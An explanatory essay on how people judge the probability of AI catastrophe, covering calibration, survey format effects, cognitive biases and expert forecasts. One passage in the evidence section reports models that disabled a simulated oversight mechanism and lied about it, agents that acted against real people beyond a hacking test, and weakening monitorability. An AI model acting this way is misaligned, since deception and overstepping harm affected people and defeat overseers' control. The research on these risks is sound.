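# Can humans be trusted to judge catastrophic AI risk on thin evidence?

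## What does it mean to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Some AI researchers think that future AI systems could kill most or all of humanity, or irreversibly take control of human affairs. Others find this implausible. Meanwhile, companies are deciding whether to train and release more capable systems, and governments are deciding whether to restrict them. Only a catastrophe would settle the question beyond argument. Decades of safe use would be strong evidence against the risk, but both kinds of evidence would come too late to inform these decisions.

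*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that fail or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Well-informed people outside government face this dilemma too. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are very high and he does not know how worried he ought to be.

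Trusting someone's judgment of the risk of an AI catastrophe can mean trusting their probabilities to match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occurs. It can also mean trusting only their ranking of risks. Someone may correctly rate a pandemic that terrorists design with AI as likelier than a takeover by AI itself, even if both of their estimates are far too high.

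A judgment of risk may also count as trustworthy if it is good enough to act on, which depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the evidence supports a probability of 20%, an adviser who estimates 5% is badly wrong but still correctly recommends the precaution. If the evidence supports 2% and the adviser estimates 0.5%, the error is much smaller in percentage points, but the adviser wrongly recommends against the precaution.

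Some decisions hardly depend on the level of risk. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). If the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, the result is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or at 40%. A critic would have to dispute whether the mathematicians' work can achieve the reduction.

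### Frequency, belief and calibration

Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding for a Saturday in June and want to know the chance of rain. They look up the weather records and find that it rained on that date in 9 of the past 30 years. That share, 30%, is a frequency. They can also use it as a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases.

The set of cases is called the reference class, and somebody has to choose it. The couple could count every June day in the town, or only June days that followed a stormy week, and each choice would give them a different rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a philosopher's chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the survival rate presumably differs from one of these groups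 to the next. People would ignore the vowels because they already have a view of what makes men live long, and they could not have got that view from the counts alone.

When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a particular Saturday, that Saturday will happen only once, so the frequency of rain on it can only be 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises defined probability through the frequencies in endless series of trials, so he held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning. Most people who make forecasts instead treat the 70% as a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes a claim.

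Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of this view, defined the number in terms of betting. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 pence, a ticket that pays one pound if it rains, that person's degree of belief in rain is 70%. Probabilities for an AI catastrophe are subjective in this sense because there are no past catastrophes to count, but the betting definition fits them poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to collect a million pounds. He could never have spent the winnings, so nobody can infer his degree of belief from the price he paid.

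Logic puts some limits on subjective probabilities. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance must give a dry day 30%, since otherwise a bookmaker could sell her a set of bets that loses her money whatever the weather. But a person can obey all the rules of probability and still be nearly certain of something absurd. Her probabilities must also fit the world, and the usual standard for this is calibration. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and on about 10% of those to which she gives 10%. It takes a long record of forecasts, rather than one day's weather, to show whether she is calibrated.

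Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help the couple choose between two Saturdays. A colleague might say 30% for days when it rains nine times in ten, and 10% for days when it rains three times in ten. His numbers are much too low, but he could still tell the couple which Saturday is more likely to be wet.

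The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both qualities. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions. If it rains, a 90% forecast of rain scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it stays dry, the two scores swap. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

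Squaring the error gives the forecaster a reason to report what she believes. Suppose she believes that rain has probability p but announces q. Her expected score is then p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and she can't change p(1 − p), so she does best when (q − p)² is zero, which happens only if she announces p.

Squared-error scores do little to distinguish between forecasters of rare events. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance this year and another gives it 0.1%, they disagree by a factor of ten. But if the disaster doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference much smaller than their ordinary errors on other questions. Human extinction is even harder to score, because anyone who calculates the score will be alive, so extinction will not have happened and the lower forecast will always score better. Researchers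 can score the same people on questions that will be resolved, such as next year's elections or the results of AI tests, but then they have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

### Which catastrophe?

People can check a forecast only if they agree on what would count as the event and by when it has to happen, and public talk about AI risk often leaves out both. The best-known shorthand is P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term was already years old when it drew new questions in September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill off humanity. Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control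 over society. Gowers uses the stricter term "x-risk" for extinction by AI alone.

At least four outcomes need separate names. Extinction means that no people are left. Forecasting researchers use "global catastrophe" for an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from a slower process in which people lose control as they come to rely on AI for important decisions. The fourth outcome is a smaller disaster that kills people but from which society recovers, such as a cyberattack with AI tools that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week.

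These outcomes overlap, but they are not stages of one process. A sudden extinction is also a global catastrophe, so nobody can consistently judge it the more probable of the two. A decline that took two centuries could end in extinction without ever meeting the five-year test. If people use AI to design a virus and then release it, hundreds of millions may die even though the AI did exactly what its users told it to do. A loss of control may also kill nobody. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes an irreversible loss of control of some systems as "not necessarily catastrophic".

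One person can hold quite different probabilities for AI risk, depending on which outcome they are judging. Suppose someone gives an irreversible loss of control a 12% chance by 2100 and thinks one in four such cases would become a global catastrophe, which makes 3%. They add 2% for catastrophes in which people misuse AI that remains under their control, so their total for global catastrophe is 5%. If they think one global catastrophe in five would end in extinction, their probability of extinction is 1%.

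| Outcome by 2100 | This imaginary person's probability |
|---|---|
| A smaller disaster in which AI plays a large part | 60% |
| Irreversible loss of control | 12% |
| Global catastrophe due to AI | 5% |
| Human extinction due to AI | 1% |

If a journalist asks for this person's P(doom), the person could honestly answer 1%, or 12% if they count an irreversible loss of control as a permanent disaster. An article could therefore present two people with identical beliefs as a sceptic and an alarmist.

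Many disagreements are real. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems become capable of undermining human control, they tend to use their capabilities that way, and people deploy them where they have the access to do it. Because the probabilities multiply, moderate differences on each condition produce a large difference overall. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, if the earlier ones hold, puts the chance of all three at 12.5%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance puts it at 0.1%.

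### What evidence exists

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe or an irreversible loss of control, so researchers can't estimate the risk from how often these have happened. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on theory, models and laboratory studies, and their findings go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed work published before December 2025 and concluded that the systems of that time lacked the abilities a loss of control would require, partly because they lost track of long tasks. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length more than triples in a year, so a reassuring test result from January applies to a much weaker system than the one in use by December. Tests have also become harder to interpret,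 because models now often recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently in real use.

Still, people who judge the risk have some evidence to work with. In laboratory experiments, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Because the instruction encouraged such behaviour, the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do. A later incident outside the laboratory prompted *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced systems. AISI had given agents internet access for a test of hacking skills, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI then paused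 its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, documents very fast gains in capability. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) examined how easily a monitor can catch an agent that does something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. That bears directly on whether people would notice an AI system's attempt to escape their control, but much less on whether a system would make one. Nobody can turn it into a probability of extinction without a further argument, about which experts disagree.

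## How do people reason about rare disasters?

Anyone who turns thin evidence into a probability relies partly on intuitions about rare events. Psychologists have studied those intuitions since the 1970s, mostly with small bets, household hazards and causes of death, because they can check people's answers in those cases. Nobody can check answers about an AI catastrophe in the same way, so the findings apply to it only by analogy.

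### Described and experienced risks

When people know the odds of an unlikely loss, they often pay more to avoid it than they would lose on average. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts to find the sure amount each student considered equivalent to the gamble. For the median student, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, although the average loss is only $5. A 95% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $84 for certain, less than the average loss of $95.

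Tversky and Kahneman described this pattern with a function that turns a probability p into a decision weight w(p), the influence the outcome has on the choice:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, a g of 0.69 fitted the students' choices. With that value, for a 1% chance of a loss, p^g is about 0.0417 and (1 − p)^g is about 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which raised to the power 1/0.69 is about 1.051. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives a weight of about 0.040, or 4%. The same calculation gives a 50% chance a weight of about 45%.

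A decision weight describes how much a probability affects someone's choice, not how likely they believe the event is. The students knew that the chance was 1% because the experimenters had told them. The formula therefore doesn't predict whether people would guess too high or too low if they had to estimate the chance themselves. People also tend to dislike bets with unknown odds, a separate effect called ambiguity aversion. A minister who believes that an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance might spend as if the chance were 4%, but the 1% estimate could still be far too low.

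The formula is also unreliable for very small chances. It gives a one-in-a-million loss about 72 times its proper weight, but the experiment included no probability below 1%. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, had warned that people either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasts of catastrophic risk, says that people treat a tiny chance as zero in most situations but exaggerate it once someone asks them to think about it. If that is right, part of the worry measured by a survey about extinction may come from being asked the question.

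Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, put the questions from the 1979 prospect theory paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker than in the original.

All these people read the odds, but *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found the reverse when people had to learn the odds for themselves. Half of the 100 students in the study read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press showed one outcome drawn from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average.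 Of the students who had read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

Much of this gap comes from small samples. The typical student pressed each button about seven or eight times, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explained the whole gap, and that students had weighed what they saw sensibly. Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that small samples were not the only cause. The best evidence on the dispute is a meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), which pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause, but that a gap remained even where small samples played almost no part.

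Experience can also override what people are told about the odds. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, most have switched to the gamble.

Nobody has experienced a disaster that has never happened. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has about a thousand harmless uses to go by, but knows about catastrophe only from descriptions. They may rely on their own experience and treat the risk as zero, or rely on the descriptions and give it more weight than its probability warrants. Two people who accept the same facts could therefore judge the risk very differently. The harmless uses are evidence, but mainly about the systems in use so far.

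### Images and feelings

Tversky and Kahneman used the term "availability" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The best-known evidence about deadly risks is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), who asked Americans to estimate how many people in the country died each year from each of 41 causes. People thought tornadoes killed more than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. In general, they overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed many of the errors to some deaths being more vivid or newsworthy than others.

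Another explanation for part of the pattern is that people who are unsure of a number tend to guess near the middle of the range. This raises their estimates for rare causes and lowers them for common ones, even without the influence of news coverage. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) tested several possible mechanisms and found that this tendency predicted people's answers about as well as the ease of recalling actual cases did.

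People can't recall an AI catastrophe, but they can imagine one. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and had some of them imagine catching it. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Many people have seen a film about killer robots, but few can picture a slow loss of human control over the economy. If the same effect applies to AI, people would overrate the risk of killer robots and underrate the risk of slowly losing control.

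In a survey for the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, respondents listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. About a quarter named AI, counting answers such as "robots" and "computers". The survey didn't measure whether those people also gave AI a higher probability, so it can't show that availability, the tendency to judge events more likely when they come to mind easily, was at work. But if it was, most Americans would have been underestimating the risk from AI compared with the dangers they did name.

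People's feelings about a technology also influence how risky they judge it to be. Paul Slovic and his collaborators call this the affect heuristic, in which people infer both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their general like or dislike of it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues gave students a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Students who read a text stressing the benefits rated the risks lower, even though the text contained no information about risk. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found that people who saw more risk saw less benefit. However, they did not replicate the finding that telling people a technology has few benefits makes them think it riskier.

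If the effect carries over to AI, people who enjoy using it will tend to underrate its dangers, and people who dislike the companies that build it will tend to overrate those dangers. Either group may misjudge a technology that is both very useful and very dangerous.

People can judge a risk in a way that looks emotional without being wrong about the numbers. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had several groups rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, put it twentieth. The laypeople didn't think nuclear power killed many people in an ordinary year, but they ranked it high because they could imagine a year in which it killed a great many. An AI catastrophe is similar, since people can learn little about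 the worst year from a record of few deaths so far.

The law professor Cass Sunstein studied cases in which strong feelings make people ignore probability. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he reports asking law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Among students who read a plain description, the median payment was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. Among those who read a vivid account of how such a cancer kills, the median was $100 at both levels. This second group did not ignore probability completely, since their average payment was about $133 at the lower risk and $241 at the higher one, but that increase was far smaller than the tenfold increase in risk.

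*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) found that probability affected what students would pay to avoid a painful electric shock much less than what they would pay to avoid losing money. The median student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of a shock, the medians were $7 and $10. It is uncertain whether emotion explains the difference. *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) found that probability had a similarly small effect for ordinary objects, and argued that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability but can't do so with something that isn't expressed as a number.

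When people neglect probability, their estimate of P(doom) has little influence on what they want done about AI, even if that estimate isn't inflated. Persuading such a person to lower it from 10% to 0.1% might not change their support for a ban on new systems. Similarly, someone might be so hopeful that AI will cure cancer that no estimate of the danger would change their mind.

### The number of victims

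Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked shoppers how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil-waste ponds. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists cite this result more than any other as evidence that people are insensitive to scale. But the questionnaire also gave the birds as a share of the whole population, and even the largest number was only about 2%. Respondents who went by the percentages would have judged the problem small, and about the same size, in all three versions.

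Psychologists have also long held that people give more to a single named victim than to a large anonymous group. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported such an effect in 2007, but Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. People may well care less about the millionth death than about the first, but the evidence is less consistent than popular accounts suggest.

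In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students, judge extinction itself. The researchers described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Almost everyone ranks these in the same order, so the researchers asked whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction. Judged by the number of deaths, the first step is four times as bad. But the second may be far worse if what matters is humanity's lost potential, because the survivors of the first could rebuild.

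In one of the public samples, only 23% chose the second step. The share rose to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It rose to 50% when people read a reminder of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they read that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that most people focus on the immediate deaths and don't think about the future unless prompted.

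This answer should not be called a bias, because philosophers disagree about what makes extinction bad. Some hold that the main harm is the loss of future generations, while others hold that people who never exist cannot lose anything. We can't settle this by counting cases, as we can with asthma deaths. Still, the results show how much survey answers can depend on what the wording brings to mind.

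People may also judge extinction quite likely and still not make preventing it the top priority. *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2023) found that the median American gave human extinction a 5% chance this century, yet people thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance means 400 million deaths in expectation. Either these people don't set priorities by expected deaths, or they don't really believe the chance is 5%.

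### Percentages and odds

People may not mean the probabilities they give for rare disasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly over a year or two) and 80 experts estimated and debated the chances of disasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Answering in percentages, the median graduate gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, and extinction caused by AI a 2% chance.

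The institute then gave people in the same sample a new version of the questions. It first showed them ten events with known odds, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower than the earlier estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

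The new version changed both the answer format and whether people saw examples, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Separating them would take two more groups, one answering in percentages after seeing the examples and one answering in odds without seeing any.

The format in which people give a probability could plausibly affect their estimates. A person who means "very unlikely" and has to write a percentage may put down 1 or 2, because few people think in thousandths of a percent, whereas "1 in X" has no obvious lower limit. Readers may also take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Anyone who made that mistake would have typed a large X to express alarm. Findings on which format is clearer are mixed. *Communication of Statistics* suggests that for risks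 below 1%, statements such as "5 in every 10,000 people" may work better than percentages with decimals, while *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency.

There is more direct evidence that the examples affected people's answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further survey in which the institute removed the rarest events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger was unsure whether they had no sense of the scale or were using the bottom of the list to say that they thought the risk was very low. In either case, the list partly determined their numbers. The examples can therefore explain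 at least part of the fall, and perhaps most of it, but the effect of the odds format alone remains unknown.

We can't assume that either of the two answers is the real one. Other surveys have also found the 5% figure. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, found medians of 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, and Coleman and colleagues' median was also 5%. But these surveys all asked for a percentage, so they may share the same distortion. The figure for AI also varies between surveys. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 15%, three times the 5% that other surveys found for extinction from all causes together. An earlier survey by the same researchers offered a choice of words, and about 66% of the public picked "not at all likely", though that question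 covered only the next ten years.

The lower answer, 1 in 15 million, is no easier to defend. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1-in-13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. The graduates' figure is more than a thousand times lower. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons. The figure also fits poorly with the graduates' other answers. Williams, who summarised the tournament's broader questions, reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500. That is hard to reconcile with a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 unless they thought nearly all the danger would come after 2100. The graduates also expected only 9 billion more people to be born, which would take about 70 years at today's birth rate.

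The change of format barely affected the graduates' view of AI's share of the total danger. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in percentages, and half in odds. But their estimate of the danger itself changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Anyone who uses such surveys therefore has much better grounds for trusting the relative size of the risks than the absolute estimates.

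Examples may also help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning deaths, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger could look up the base rate.

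### From bias to error

Writers on both sides of the AI debate appeal to this research. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky used availability and insensitivity to scale to explain why people don't take threats to humanity seriously enough. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker used availability to explain why people are too quick to believe that things are getting worse, and dismissed fears about AI. Both can use availability because it raises the risk estimates of people who have just watched a film about rogue machines and lowers those of people who can't picture such a disaster.

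Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of some AI disaster. Suppose also that vivid stories triple a person's estimate to 6%, and years of harmless experience with AI then divide it by ten, to 0.6%. A critic who has noticed only the effect of the stories will say that 0.6% is too high and recommend a lower number, which would make the error worse. To show that a bias has made an estimate wrong, the critic would need to show that the bias affects these people on this question, estimate how large it is, and establish that nothing cancels it. None of the experiments above does this for AI risk.

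Discovering a bias can still be a good reason to give someone's number less weight. If a thermometer is stuck at 5 degrees, its reading is no evidence of the temperature, but that doesn't mean the day is warm. Likewise, if a person would have said 10% whatever the facts were, it is sensible to ignore the 10% and look at the arguments, but the bias is no reason to adopt 0.001% instead.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a more radical objection in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), arguing that researchers often see a bias where people are behaving sensibly. On his view, which he calls ecological rationality, a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to the environment where someone uses it. Some apparent errors also come from how experimenters word the question. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students problems such as estimating how likely a woman with a positive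 mammogram is to have breast cancer. Students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled many later experiments and found a smaller but still large improvement, from 4% to 24%.

This defence applies to some of the behaviour described above. Someone who presses a button seven times, never sees the rare loss and then discounts it is using the only information they have. A special dread of events that kill many people at once may also have made sense once, because such an event could wipe out a small band of humans that would have survived the same number of deaths spread over years. That reasoning holds fully for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

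But Gigerenzer has also shown that dread can lead people into greater danger. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he calculated that about 350 more people than usual died on American roads in the three months after the attacks of 2001 because so many people drove instead of flying. That is more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. People can trust a rule of thumb when it works in a particular environment, and they learn whether it works from feedback. They have had no such feedback on their intuitions about an AI catastrophe. So the ecological argument is a good answer to those who dismiss an intuition merely because it resembles a laboratory bias, but it doesn't show that the intuition is accurate.

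### Do experts share these biases?

Even experts can judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader event that includes it. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group. A detailed story about how an AI system might escape and seize power could mislead a specialist in the same way.

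People can also underestimate a risk when they don't break it down into specific causes. When Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students what share of deaths had natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. An expert who thinks of "AI catastrophe" as a single vague category may therefore underestimate its probability.

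*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes how scientists judged a remote chance of destroying the world. Before a US government laboratory started up a particle collider in 2000, critics had raised the possibility that it might create a form of matter that would eventually consume the Earth. One calculation in the laboratory's safety report put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the report called "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson points out that this chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths, and that US regulators often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The figure was an upper limit rather than a best estimate, a second version of the report lowered it to 1 in 100,000, and physicists had other reasons to think the real risk was far smaller. Still, anyone who had multiplied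 the original limit by the world's population would probably not have called it comfortable.

Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent errors of judgment. Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that US intelligence agents changed their choices more than college students did when the same outcomes were described as gains or as losses, and were more confident in those choices. But *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) cites evidence that intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. Forecasters with that habit would give unlikely disasters too high a probability.

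People with a record of accurate forecasts do better. In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), superforecasters equalled or beat both ordinary forecasters and students on laboratory tests of consistent and coherent judgment. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes a test of sensitivity to scale. Ordinary forecasters gave the Syrian government a 40% chance of falling within three months and 41% within six, as if the extra three months hardly mattered. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%. But these probabilities were in the tens of percent, and the skill may not extend to telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

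Good judgment also doesn't guarantee agreement about AI. The tournament's specialists remained more pessimistic than its superforecasters after four months of discussion, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the odds format with examples on either group. One employee expected it to affect them less than the public, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. A critic replied, in the discussion below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% chance of extinction by AI would become 1 in 33,000.

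Researchers can partly test how well people judge rare disasters without waiting for one. Karger proposes asking people for the probabilities of rare events with known rates, such as death by lightning or by a falling fridge, in several formats to see which produces the most accurate answers. In 2024 the institute had begun such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov. With a few hundred participants, some formats were already producing more accurate answers than others. However, a format that improves estimates of these known risks may not improve estimates of AI risk.

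## What do experts and forecasters estimate, and how accurate have they been?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts questions about AI to a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities on the assumption that something else happens. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

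| Global catastrophe caused by AI | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each of these figures assumes a particular pace of progress, so an overall estimate also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Suppose an expert accepts both figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, ignores everything between the two scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. With a 75% chance, it is 8%.

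Speed alone may not explain the fivefold difference for 2050 and 2100. Panellists may also have considered that companies and governments might compete more fiercely in a world where AI overtakes people by 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

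The panel also judged a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. So the public isn't always more alarmed about AI than specialists. Superforecasters can also expect serious harm from AI and give extinction a very low probability without contradiction, because even a global catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the 50 required here.

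Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it happens by 2035. For the median expert, this implies about a 31% chance by 2035, so people will be able to check this part of the forecast within ten years. Panellists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. These shares partly depend on how people classify disasters. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered the non-AI risks large in their own right.

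### A panel with much higher figures

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports probabilities that look far more alarming. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Assuming nobody takes further precautions specific to AI, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. The LEAP experts put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress.

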